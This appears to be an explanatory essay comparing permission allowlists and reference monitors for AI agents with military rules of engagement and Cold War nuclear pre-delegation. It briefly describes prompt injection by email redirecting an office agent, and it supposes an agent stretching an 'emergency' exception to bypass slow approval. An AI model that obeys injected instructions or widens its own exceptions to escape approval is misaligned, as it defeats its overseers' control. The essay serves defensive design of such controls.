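# Restricting AI agents to permitted actions: lessons from military rules of engagement

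## Permitted-action lists, rules of engagement and the two ways they fail

An allowlist for an artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a list, written in advance, of the actions the agent may take. Software refuses any other action or refers it to a person. Armed forces have a similar practice called rules of engagement, which are directives that set when, where and how they may use force. In both cases, someone with authority tries to decide before an event what others may do during it. Armed forces have decades of experience with such rules, including several disasters, while AI agents have been in wide use for only a few years.

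### How a list confines an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that works on a user's behalf by calling tools in a loop. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a summary of what recent emails say about some event. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves the messages and writes a text file, using a tool call for each step. The model only produces text, so a tool call is text in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and the values to use, such as a recipient, a subject and a body. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces another call or a final answer. The agent's action space is the set of all calls available to it.

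For example, an office agent might work for a manager, Ruth, using a mail system with tools to read, send, forward and delete messages. Ruth wants the agent to read her mail and write to one colleague, Daniel, so her allowlist has two entries: read any message in her mailbox, and send a message if the recipient is Daniel's address. A checking program, which security engineers call a reference monitor, sits between the model and the mail system. When the model produces a call to write to Daniel, the monitor compares the tool and recipient with the entries, finds a match and passes the call on. A call to write to anyone else matches neither entry, so the monitor does not pass it on.

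Ruth could instead have typed "write only to Daniel" into the agent's instructions. That would be an instructed limit, which holds only as reliably as the model follows instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a guard that is itself a model and refuses correctly 99% of the time leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. Attackers can easily reach the agent by email, because it reads whatever arrives in the mailbox, and a message can contain hidden instructions meant to redirect it (prompt injection). The monitor imposes an enforced limit, which applies whatever the model produces, provided the agent cannot alter it. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for writing such policies, in which the agent may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals.

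Most possible actions are not on Ruth's list, so much depends on how the monitor handles unlisted actions. A default-deny monitor forbids them. Under default-allow, they are permitted, so the list's author has to write prohibitions instead. *Tether* (2026) describes two policy languages for agents, Cedar and Dogwood, that deny by default. Many systems can also ask a person to decide. *Agentao* (2026), a framework for running agents, maps every proposed call to one of three results: allow, deny, or prompt a person for confirmation. In *Trident* (2026), a call that no task rule covers goes to the user, provided it does not break a more basic policy that applies to every task. Referring a decision upward and waiting for an answer is called escalation, and it works only if someone is available to answer.

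### Where default-deny comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) give the classic statement of the idea behind permitted-action lists in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argued that the designers of a large system will think too little about some objects, so it is safer if nobody can reach those by default.

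Saltzer and Schroeder's other argument is that mistakes in a permission-based system are easier to notice. Such a mistake tends to make the system refuse something it should have allowed, and a user who cannot open a file soon complains. A mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may never be noticed in normal use. This is a strong argument for files, but it assumes that a refusal is harmless while it lasts. Saltzer and Schroeder took this for granted when they called refusal "a safe situation". It can be false for a soldier, or for an agent that has to act in an emergency.

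Two more of the eight principles apply to agents. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Least privilege requires that each program and user have only the powers the job needs, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Ruth's list is an attempt to apply least privilege, as it prevents the agent from deleting mail, which the agent doesn't need to do.

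Least privilege was easier to apply when a program had one job. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent whose task is to post a comment on item 745 in a software project's issue tracker. It needs access only to that page and its comment box. When the user then asks for a summary of the same item, the agent needs different permissions. The secure option is to wipe the agent's working memory and derive a new policy from the new request, but the agent then loses what it had learned. Keeping the memory means deriving the new policy while the memory still contains untrusted text.

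### Rules of engagement, standing authority and pre-delegation

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a manual intended for any nation's forces, describes rules of engagement as authorisations for, or limits on, the use of force, the positioning of forces and the use of particular capabilities. The rules do not assign missions or give tactical instructions, which come in separate orders. Like an allowlist, they can permit a soldier to fire without ordering the soldier to do so. Some nations treat them as guidance and others as lawful commands. Either way, they are instructed limits, because a rifle will fire whether or not the rules permit it. They also differ from Ruth's list in that a soldier under attack may have a permission the rules don't include, whereas the office agent has nothing comparable. International law and the domestic law of all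 nations recognise a right of self-defence, and some nations keep that right outside their rules of engagement.

Standing authority is permission that holds until someone withdraws it, so the holder need not ask each time. Cole and colleagues list standing directives among the forms that rules of engagement take. Ruth's permission for the agent to write to Daniel is also a standing authority, because she gave it once and the agent uses it every day without asking her again. This saves time, but the permission can outlast the circumstances in which it made sense, and withdrawing it can cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that when an owner revokes access to a file while someone is using it, letting that person finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting off access at once may severely disrupt the work.

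Pre-delegation goes further by giving a subordinate, in advance and under stated conditions, a power that the superior normally keeps. Ruth might authorize the agent to write to the company's security desk if the desk reports a break-in and she cannot be reached for half an hour. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, build such conditions into software, with delegations that can expire after ten seconds or hold only while the agent operates inside the company's network. The safety of a conditional delegation depends on who establishes that the condition has been met. If the agent learns of the break-in from an email, anyone able to send a convincing email can switch the power on. *Trident* avoids this problem in its example of an agent paying a caterer, because it takes the account number only from the company's vendor records. If a message gives a different number, it does not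 match the records and the payment fails.

### Over-permission and over-restriction

A list can let a harmful action through (over-permission) or block an action that the situation requires (over-restriction). A single event that Ruth did not foresee can produce both failures from the same two entries, so they are not simply the result of a list being too loose or too strict.

Suppose an intruder gets into Daniel's mail account and uses it to ask Ruth for the staff salary file. The agent drafts a reply with the file attached, and the monitor lets it go out because Daniel's address is on the list. Default-deny does not prevent this over-permission, because it blocks only actions that are not on the list. An hour later, the IT department warns all staff that Daniel's account has been compromised and asks anyone who has sent it anything to tell the security desk at once. The agent reads the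 warning and tries to email the desk. The result is over-restriction, because no entry on the list matches this email and the monitor either refuses it or refers it to Ruth, who is on a flight.

The monitor worked correctly both times. *Agenra* acknowledges this limit in its own design. The monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy, and if an attacker has corrupted the company directory, it can follow its lookup rule correctly and still get the wrong address. Ruth can't fix the list just by shortening or lengthening it. If she removes Daniel, the agent is useless for its daily work. If she adds the whole company, the warning gets through, but the intruder can also carry out another theft from whichever account they enter next.

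She could refine the list to permit mail to Daniel only if it contains no personal data. A program can compare two addresses without error, but deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement, usually that of another model. Such a judge will sometimes block mail that contains no personal data and sometimes allow mail that does. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a standard statistical result to show that, for any rate of missed violations the owner will tolerate, no rule using the same information can push the rate of wrongly blocked calls below a certain minimum. Reducing misses therefore generally means blocking more legitimate calls, unless the judge gets better information.

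Ray also measured how much blocking an agent's calls reduced task completion in a particular case. Attackers tried to redirect an agent in 949 test episodes, and 45 of the attacks succeeded without a gate. A strict gate reduced that number to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls and lowered the share of tasks completed from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but 30 attacks still succeeded, which was not a statistically significant drop from 45. These results come from small models and two particular gates, so the numbers will not carry over to other agents. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), however, refusing certain calls raised the number of tasks completed, because those calls would have silently corrupted records that the rest of the task depended on.

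### What a monitor can and cannot guarantee

Suppose Ruth had foreseen the break-in and put the security desk on the list. The agent could then send the warning, but nothing would make it do so. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that this limit applies to all monitors that watch a program's steps as they occur and stop the program when it is about to break the policy. These include firewalls and most of the access controls in operating systems.

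Such a monitor bases its decisions only on the steps taken so far, so it must reject a sequence of actions at a definite point, after which no continuation could satisfy the policy. Schneider showed that monitors of this class can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite opening part such that every continuation of that part also violates the policy. "The agent never writes to anyone but Daniel" is a safety property, since one message to someone else breaks the rule permanently. "The agent eventually warns the security desk" is not, because however long the agent has failed to send the warning, its next action might be to send it. The monitor could therefore never reject the sequence at any point, and stopping the agent would only ensure that the warning was never sent.

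Schneider gives the example of a seller whom a customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything other than deliver the service, but it has no remedy if the seller stops. Adding a deadline does not help much. "Warn the desk within an hour" is formally a safety property, because after an hour the violation is definite and permanent. But a monitor enforces rules by halting the program, and the hour still runs out after the program halts. If the deadline is a number of steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by freezing the agent before the last step, which satisfies the rule even though the agent has warned nobody.

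Tightening a policy that only prohibits actions never breaks its guarantee, because a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one. Even an agent that is permitted to do nothing satisfies every prohibition. A proof that an agent will never do certain things therefore does not show whether the policy is too restrictive for the agent to do its work.

Some monitors can do more than stop a program. Ray gives the example of a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can hold a payment back until the confirmation arrives, but not if it must pass or block each irreversible call immediately. Schneider's limit would also not apply to a monitor that could write to the security desk itself, though someone would still have had to foresee the need and program the message.

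Even the guarantee against bad actions depends on how well its terms are defined. Schneider cautioned that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way the program can send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Opening an email, for example, can load a picture from an outside server, which tells the sender that someone has read the email. Ruth's list permits reading, so it also permits this small act of sending. The problem is harder with general-purpose tools. For tools that each do one thing, such as copying a file, *Tether* could directly state a rule against uploading copies of a certain file. It could only approximate that rule for a tool that runs any typed command.

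### Rules fixed in advance and standards judged case by case

Ruth could also tell the agent to write to whoever has a legitimate need, instead of listing recipients. Lawyers call this a choice between a rule and a standard. A speed limit is a rule, because the legislature fixes its content before anyone drives. A ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counted as too fast. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the work each requires. A rule usually takes more work to create, because someone has to decide the right answer in advance for all the cases it covers. A standard is easier to write but harder to use, since people must work out what it requires each time they act, and a judge must do so again later.

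Whether a rule or a standard takes less effort therefore depends largely on the number of cases. Let R be the effort of writing a rule and r the effort of each use, and let S and s be the same for a standard. Over n cases, the rule takes less effort when n × (s − r) is greater than R − S. Suppose Ruth needs an hour to settle her list, while the standard takes no time to write. If judging a message under the standard takes two minutes and the monitor can check the list in no time, the list saves time after thirty messages. Daily mail to Daniel reaches that number quickly. A break-in at Daniel's account may happen once or never, and countless other events are just as unlikely, so writing a rule for each would take far more effort than it saves. Ibrahim and Li similarly call it infeasible to list all of an agent's allowed operations, and propose limiting the documents and systems it can reach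 instead.

Kaplow distinguished when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A crude rule will cover cases it should not and miss cases it should cover. When the rule restricts actions, these errors are over-restriction and over-permission. More detail reduces both errors but makes the rule harder to write.

The comparison needs one adjustment for agents and armed forces. A court applies a standard after the act, and the prospect of its judgement is supposed to guide people beforehand. But nobody can recall a salary file once it has been sent or a missile once it has been launched, so the agent itself, a second model or a person to whom the monitor escalates the decision has to judge the action first. This causes delay, which does the most harm in an emergency, the kind of rare event for which writing a rule seemed to take too much work. Under pre-delegation, a superior does that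 work in advance, even though the event may never come, because there may be no time to ask when it does.

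## How the United States and NATO write and change rules of engagement

The US armed forces keep one set of rules of engagement in force at all times and adjust it for each operation. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issued the current Standing Rules of Engagement in June 2005 with the approval of the Secretary of Defense. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy with the secret parts redacted in response to a freedom-of-information request. The rules guide commanders in using force for missions and in self-defense. Superiors can restrict the force a commander uses for a mission, but they cannot take away the commander's right to defend the unit.

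*Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, by the Army lawyer Corn (2016), traces the US rules to instructions the Joint Chiefs issued to naval forces in 1981. US and Soviet ships routinely followed each other at sea, so the instructions had to protect aircraft carriers from a surprise attack without letting a captain start a war over a minor provocation. They came out of a 1979 study that aimed to put the basic statements on self-defence into one document and add a list of further measures for commanders to choose from. The Joint Chiefs extended the rules to all forces in 1986, changed them in 1988 after disasters involving the warships USS Stark and USS Vincennes, and replaced them with the first Standing Rules in 1994. Corn wrote in 2016 that a revision was under way, but the Joint Staff's list of January 2026 still showed the 2005 instruction as current.

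### The right of self-defence

Under the standing rules, a unit commander always has the right and the duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property under their designated protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that would impede US forces in their mission, such as recovering their own personnel. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and people at any level may judge whether force is imminent from all the facts they know at the time.

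No supplemental measure can take away a unit commander's right to defend the unit, but the commander can restrict self-defence by individual members because the rules treat it as part of the unit's. A captain can therefore order a company to hold fire when someone threatens it, but a general cannot use a supplemental measure to stop the captain from defending the company. Troops acting in self-defence should give a warning if time permits, and they may use force only while the threat continues. Their response may be more intense than the attack, but it should not exceed what they need to stop it decisively.

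In Kaplow's terms, hostile intent is a standard, because someone has to work out what it means in each case. The instruction gives examples of suspicious behaviour, most of them still secret, but states that "no list of actions" will define hostile intent in every case. An aircraft flying towards a ship may be about to attack, but its crew could also be lost, in distress, defecting or controlled by hijackers. The instruction tells commanders to consider these possibilities before they fire. It therefore leaves this urgent decision to their judgement, although it contains hundreds of numbered places for rules.

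Commanders can avoid this judgement if an authorised superior declares an enemy force hostile, which only a limited number of officials may do. US troops then need to establish only that a person belongs to that force, whatever the person is doing. They may attack its members on sight, unless those members are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness.

### Two kinds of supplemental measure

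Supplemental measures adapt the standing rules to a mission. The instruction numbers them according to who may adopt them. The combatant commanders in the table's middle row are the senior officers responsible for US operations in a region of the world or for a particular function.

| Measures | Who may adopt them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 001–099 | The President or Secretary of Defense | 009: protect and evacuate designated citizens of other countries |
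| 100–199 | Combatant commanders, unless the Secretary withholds the power | 110: use riot control agents, such as pepper spray |
| 200–699 | Lower commanders, unless a superior withholds the power | 257: stay a stated distance away from a coast |

According to *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter by Army lawyers in the 2020 *Operational Law Handbook*, measures that senior leaders reserve for themselves or for combatant commanders generally permit something that is otherwise restricted, while measures open to lower commanders only add restrictions. The instruction is less consistent. Its opening pages describe all measures numbered 100 and above as ways to limit force, but its example of measure 110 is a request for permission, which supports the lawyers' reading.

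If no measure applies, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic they have, except those that need approval from the Secretary or a combatant commander. This makes the US rules default-allow. Commanders do not have to ask permission for each rifle, mortar or ambush, and the Army lawyers warn against such requests.

The same instruction contains a second set of rules with the opposite default, under which any weapon or tactic the rules do not approve needs the Secretary's permission. These rules cover security duties at military installations and most operations on US territory, such as helping the police during a riot. However, they approve pepper spray for operations other than war, so troops at home can have standing authority to use a weapon that a commander abroad must request. A default applies only to cases the written rules leave out, so it is a poor guide to how strictly those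 rules treat a particular weapon.

### A request for pepper spray

The instruction includes a model message in which the commander of a fictional task force asks to use pepper spray. The officer on the scene wants it to protect the force's people and buildings, because indiscriminate crime is common in the area. The guards could already shoot an attacker if self-defence required it, but they need higher approval for the spray. The level of approval a weapon needs therefore doesn't depend only on how much harm it does. The Army lawyers give other reasons for restricting weapons, including world opinion and the risk of provoking an opponent.

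Operations officers lead the task force's staff in drafting the request, and a lawyer assists. The message gives the number of the measure, 110, and explains why the force needs it. A serial number lets the reply identify the request. In the model, the task force sends the message directly to its combatant commander, with copies to the Secretary, the Chairman and other commands. A request from a smaller unit must first pass through each headquarters above it, and any of them can refuse it. Lawyers at a higher headquarters may also reply that the unit already has the authority.

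The combatant commander can approve measure 110 unless the Secretary has withheld that power. A request for a measure numbered below 100 has to continue through the Chairman to the Secretary. The Army lawyers advise units to make such requests only rarely, because senior officials have already considered those restrictions carefully. The unit has to explain why the existing rules do not suit its mission, and a good reason is that the people who wrote the rules could not have foreseen the mission. A unit can use this procedure only if it has time to write a message and wait for the answer.

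After approval, the task force must still send the new rule to its units and train them to apply it, which adds to the delay. Joint Staff J7's *Authorities* (2016), a paper by the staff who train US joint headquarters, gives the example of riot control agents. Forces often need such non-lethal measures early in a mission, but these usually take longer to approve, distribute and train for. The trainers had seen headquarters whose rules lagged behind a changing mission, which could endanger both the mission and the troops. They recommend a permanent working group that prepares requests before a crisis, and an officer in the operations centre who tracks each request. This preparation reduces the delay only for changes that the group can anticipate.

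An approval message can also withdraw earlier measures. In another of the instruction's examples, two fictional countries, Purple and Yellow, are fighting along their border. A US commander tells ships to stay 50 nautical miles from both coasts and to warn American merchant vessels away. When the fighting stops, a second message cancels the 50-mile limit and orders the ships to watch the forces of a third country, Orange, which may try to restart the conflict. The second message also lists the instruction about merchant vessels as still in force. Listing the new, cancelled and continuing measures together makes a unit less likely to follow an outdated rule.

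### Why superiors must hear about tighter rules

A commander who wants more authority must request it, but commanders at any level may restrict the rules without asking. Some permission software for AI agents similarly requires approval to loosen a permission list but not to tighten it. Under the US rules, commanders who tighten rules that the Secretary approved must inform the Secretary, through the Chairman, as soon as practicable. If time is critical, they notify both at the same time.

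Suppose the Secretary has approved rules that do not restrict unobserved indirect fire, which means firing artillery or mortars at a target nobody is watching. A task force commander who worries about civilians then restricts it. The restriction can take effect immediately, but officials in Washington learn that troops now have fewer options than the approved rules gave them. Saltzer and Schroeder expected users to complain when a computer wrongly refused them access. A soldier who needs artillery support may not have time to complain, so superiors need to know about the restriction before the emergency. Notification gives them a chance to question the restriction, though it does not establish whether the restriction is a mistake.

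### The Sanremo and NATO catalogues

The *Sanremo Handbook*, by Cole and colleagues, provides a similar menu of rules. It numbers them by subject, such as 20–29 for accomplishing a mission and 90–99 for operations at sea, and each subject has spare numbers for future rules. Some entries contain the word "SPECIFY", which the drafter replaces with details such as a distance, weapon or nationality. A drafter can also mark a rule as retained. Units then have the rule in their orders but cannot use it until a named commander activates it, either for one case or for a set period, area or mission.

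The Sanremo catalogue has the opposite default from the US rules for operations abroad. If the rules do not address an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. The only other exception is ordinary rights of navigation and overflight, which need no rule unless someone wants to restrict them. For example, if an order does not mention unobserved indirect fire, a commander using the Sanremo rules has to request authority for it. A US order that does not mention it generally permits it, so a US commander who fears that tactic has to remember to restrict it.

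Both systems let commanders tighten rules but not loosen them beyond what their superiors approved. The Sanremo approach is closer to the allowlist for Ruth's office agent, except that it allows for self-defence. That exception is less secure than the US one, because some nations let higher authorities limit even a unit's self-defence.

NATO has its own catalogue, MC 362/1, which *The Development of NATO's Rules of Engagement* (Lin, 2014) dates to 30 June 2003. Corn describes rules 421 to 424, which NATO's force in Afghanistan based on this catalogue. They allow deliberate attacks on people who have shown hostile intent or committed hostile acts but whose behaviour does not amount to an imminent attack. Units had to seek authority from a higher headquarters to strike such targets under the 421 series, so without a rule permitting these attacks, a unit could carry them out only if it could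 claim self-defence. This does not show that NATO applies the same default to every action outside its catalogue.

### When self-defence replaces a request

NATO's catalogue defines "imminent" as "manifest, instant, and overwhelming", which is much narrower than the US definition. American troops in a multinational force follow the force's rules for the mission if the Secretary authorises it, but they keep their own right of self-defence. In Afghanistan, a US unit could therefore ask for authority under the 421 series or decide that the target posed an imminent threat under the broader American definition. One anonymous military lawyer told Corn that units frequently cited hostile intent instead of making the request. This is one officer's account, but Corn also cites other writers who had deployed and raised similar concerns.

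An emergency exception for an AI agent could have the same effect. If the agent decides what counts as an emergency, it can use the exception to avoid a slow approval process. The list of permitted actions would still look strict, but how much it restricted the agent would depend on how broadly the agent interpreted "emergency".

Those who write the rules can stretch the exception too. In the second battle of Fallujah, Iraq, in 2004, US Marines' orders declared no force hostile and limited them to self-defence. But under the same orders, they had to treat anyone openly carrying a weapon in the area as showing hostile intent, unless there was evidence to the contrary. The drafters had replaced a judgement about behaviour with a simple test of appearance. Corn argues that this effectively allowed Marines to attack a whole class of people on sight and call it self-defence. He accepts that the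 drafters meant to limit civilian casualties, and that the laws of war would have permitted most such attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan on other grounds. But he worries that soldiers learn a broad idea of self-defence and apply it elsewhere. An officer told him that soldiers sent to Haiti for disaster relief in 2010 arrived with an overly aggressive attitude from their tours in Afghanistan.

It is also disputed whether a soldier keeps the right of self-defence after breaking the rules. Lieutenant Michael Behenna took a detainee to a remote place in Iraq, interrogated him at gunpoint without permission and shot him. Behenna said the man had thrown a piece of concrete and reached for the gun. A military appeals court held that Behenna had lost the right of self-defence by unlawfully assaulting the detainee. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals objected that unauthorised conduct should not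 automatically remove that right in a combat zone. Corn sides with the court because he thinks soldiers use force under authority from the state, not under a personal right that overrides their orders. On this view, the self-defence exception is itself a delegated power, and a soldier who exceeds it cannot rely on it to escape the consequences.

### Rules that soldiers can remember

*Rules of Engagement*, written by Army lawyers, advises drafters not to prescribe tactics in the rules, because doing so only makes troops less flexible. Strategy belongs in other orders, and safety steps for handling weapons belong in standard procedures. The rules should not repeat the laws of war at length either, although a commander may emphasise a point that matters for the mission, such as the protection of cultural sites. The rules should be easy to understand, remember and apply under stress, with as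 few qualifications as possible.

Soldiers often carry a card that summarises the rules for their mission. It typically names any forces that superiors have declared hostile, the people and property that soldiers may protect with deadly force, and the circumstances in which they may detain someone. The lawyers recommend short sentences with one idea in each. They also warn that nobody will be able to read the card in a crisis, so it cannot replace training. A monitor that checks an AI agent's calls can consult a long list every time, but the people who write the list or approve exceptions to it face the same constraint as soldiers.

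Soldiers train with role players whose behaviour gradually changes. At a mock checkpoint, armed men may approach calmly, become agitated and then open fire. In another exercise, someone tries to steal packaged meals. The soldier may use some force to stop the theft, but not deadly force. If the thief then threatens the soldier's life, the soldier may use deadly force in self-defence, but still not to save the meals. These exercises teach soldiers to notice when a different rule applies, which is hard to learn from a card.

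Another problem is that old cards stay in soldiers' pockets after the rules change. The lawyers suggest printing each new version on different-coloured paper and destroying the old cards, or dating every card. If planners know in advance that the rules will change between phases of an operation, they should put all the phases on one card. In 1983, US Marines in Beirut had two sets of rules, one on a blue card and one on a white card. That October, a car bomb at their compound killed 241 Americans. A Defense Department commission concluded that the two cards, together with the mission statement and the original rules, had contributed to a mindset that left the force less ready for the attack.

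## Nuclear release authority delegated in advance, 1957 to 1968

A commander who wants to use pepper spray can ask permission and wait for a reply, but in the 1950s US officials feared that a commander asking to use nuclear weapons might never receive an answer. A Soviet attack could arrive too fast for anyone to consult the president, or it could kill the president and cut communications. President Dwight Eisenhower therefore authorised a few senior officers in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. Historians had known the outline of this arrangement for years, but almost no documents about it were public before the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The Archive is a research organisation in Washington that presses the government to release secret records.

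### Eisenhower's instructions

Eisenhower first delegated authority to air defence forces, approving instructions in late 1956 that let them use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957, and officials then spent more than two years turning them into instructions for individual commanders. The recipients included the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command, which would have led a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Up to seven commanders had such authority, according to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*.

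The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, much of which is still secret, sets out the conditions. A commander could act only when there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or a successor, and the authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach either. Commanders also had to ensure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation". Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, they needed confirmation, through procedures the president had approved, that the attack had happened.

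The instructions covered only large attacks, so that a border incident could not set off a nuclear war. But they mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces overseas (Burr 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). If Soviet troops had overwhelmed US forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the European commander could have responded with nuclear weapons.

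President Lyndon Johnson approved an updated version of Eisenhower's advance delegation in March 1964, which he understood to be basically the same as the original. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described the four emergencies it covered in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Purpose | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
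|---|---|---|
| Stop a nuclear attack on the US by air or through space | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Stop an imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Retaliate for a nuclear attack on the US | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
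| Answer a major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort that does not endanger the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom where a nuclear explosion would do the least harm to civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons against purely military forces was a much less serious decision. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower also said at a meeting in December 1958 that he did not want senior commanders to pass their authority to use nuclear weapons down to subordinates, such as the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe, without the president's specific approval.

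### What changed in 1968

By the mid-1960s the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. The *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) record that on 14 October Defense Secretary Clark Clifford proposed three changes. The existing orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing. Clifford wanted the response to go to one country or the other, and to allow a limited response if the attack was small or accidental. He also wanted a conventional attack to receive a conventional response. The third change split the instructions into two documents, including a reference paper that listed agreements with other countries about nuclear weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, supported the changes and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the revision the next day.

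Bundy's summary had named only the Soviet Union as the target for retaliation, so it is unclear why China was included. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) offers a likely explanation. The Single Integrated Operational Plan, a US nuclear war plan first drawn up in 1960, treated the Soviet Union and its allies, including China, as one set of targets. A later version let the president spare individual countries, but the 1964 instructions apparently did not tell commanders to do the same if there was no president to give the order, a case the planners had forgotten or not yet addressed.

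The instructions had also outlasted the strategy behind them. In the 1950s, NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in a major war in Europe. By 1967 it had moved away from an automatic nuclear response, and the Soviet Union could do enormous damage in return. Burr does not know why the revision took until 1968. An emergency permission can go years without anyone using it, so ordinary work does not expose its mistakes, such as the risk here that a commander might attack the wrong country.

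It is not publicly known whether any such authority exists today. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the United States planned in 1976 to revoke at least some of it, but the National Security Archive cites research by the analyst Bruce Blair indicating that the authority continued into the late 1980s.

### The always/never dilemma

In testimony to the US Senate, Duke University political scientist Peter Feaver called this problem the "always/never dilemma" (*Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, 2017). Nuclear weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, even after a devastating surprise attack. If an enemy believed that a well-designed first strike would leave the weapons unusable, it would have a strong reason to strike first. But the weapons must never be used accidentally or without authorisation, because a single explosion could start an escalation that destroys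 much of civilisation.

Many safeguards help meet one requirement but make the other harder to meet. From the later Cold War, for example, the United States fitted some weapons near potential battlefields with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. They protect against theft and misuse, but a crew without the code cannot fire. Pre-delegation has the opposite effect. It stops an enemy from disarming the country by killing its leaders, but it also means more people can start a nuclear war by mistake.

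"Always" and "never" correspond to the two ways a permission list can be wrong. It can be too restrictive, so that weapons are not fired when the situation requires it, or too permissive, so that they are launched wrongfully. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded refusal as safe, but Feaver distinguishes failing safe from failing "impotent", which means being unable to act when necessary.

Feaver and Geers add a third requirement, that elected civilians keep much tighter control over nuclear weapons than over others. Pre-delegation makes this harder because it is meant for when all contact with the president is lost, so the commander must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order. The commander could use the same means to make an unauthorised order look genuine to the crews below. A lock that only the president could open would make the delegation useless. The conditions in Eisenhower's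 instructions were therefore instructed limits, and depended on the integrity of the officers who received them.

### When delegation is worth the risk

A simple model compares the expected losses, meaning the size of each loss multiplied by its probability. Let *a* be the chance, during a crisis, of an attack that requires an immediate response. Let *f* be the chance that the commander cannot get a decision from the president in time, given such an attack, and let *F* be the loss from failing to respond. On the other side, *m* is the extra chance of wrongful or mistaken use that delegation creates, and *M* is the loss if that happens. Delegation is better when

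a × f × F > m × M.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack is 1%, the link to the president fails half the time, and failing to respond causes a loss of 100 units. Keeping the decision with the president then has an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5. If delegation adds a 0.1% chance of wrongful use, which would cause a loss of 200 units, its expected loss is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, so the president should delegate.

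Suppose engineers improve the link so that it fails only 10% of the time. The expected loss from keeping the decision drops to 0.1, and the president should no longer delegate. With these numbers, delegating is better only if the link fails more than 20% of the time. The president should also keep the decision if the link still fails half the time but a wrongful launch would mean a loss of 1,000 units, because the expected loss from delegating rises to 1.0, twice the loss from keeping the decision.

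The model helps to explain the pattern in Bundy's summary. Air defence missiles are useful only for the few minutes when bombers are within range, so waiting for a decision will often mean failing to act. Using them by mistake is also less dangerous, because they would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, while a missile landing on Soviet territory would put great pressure on Moscow to retaliate. Feaver and Geers therefore consider the case for delegation much stronger for defensive weapons. The political scientist Vipin Narang makes the related point that some nuclear states cannot build communications as robust as those of the United States, and may loosen their control over weapons as a crisis develops.

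In the model, a better link reduces only the left side, because a commander who holds everything needed to launch can misuse it whether or not the link is working. If misuse were possible only while the link was down, a better link would reduce both sides and might not change the answer. The model also leaves out deterrence. Delegation could make an attack less likely if the enemy knew that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. But Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Soviet leaders could at most suspect that the instructions existed, so secrecy removed much of the deterrent benefit without reducing the risk of a mistake.

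The same comparison applies to the office agent's power to warn the security desk when Ruth is unreachable. An unnecessary warning wastes a few minutes of someone's time, so it is sensible to delegate this power even if she is rarely out of contact. The case for letting the agent delete every mailbox that might be compromised would be much weaker.

### Soviet tactical weapons in Cuba

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent troops and nuclear missiles to Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced their discovery on 22 October and imposed a naval blockade, while US forces prepared for a possible invasion. Besides the long-range missiles, the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, had 98 warheads for tactical weapons, which are meant for use against nearby forces. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 80 warheads for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets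 and six aircraft bombs.

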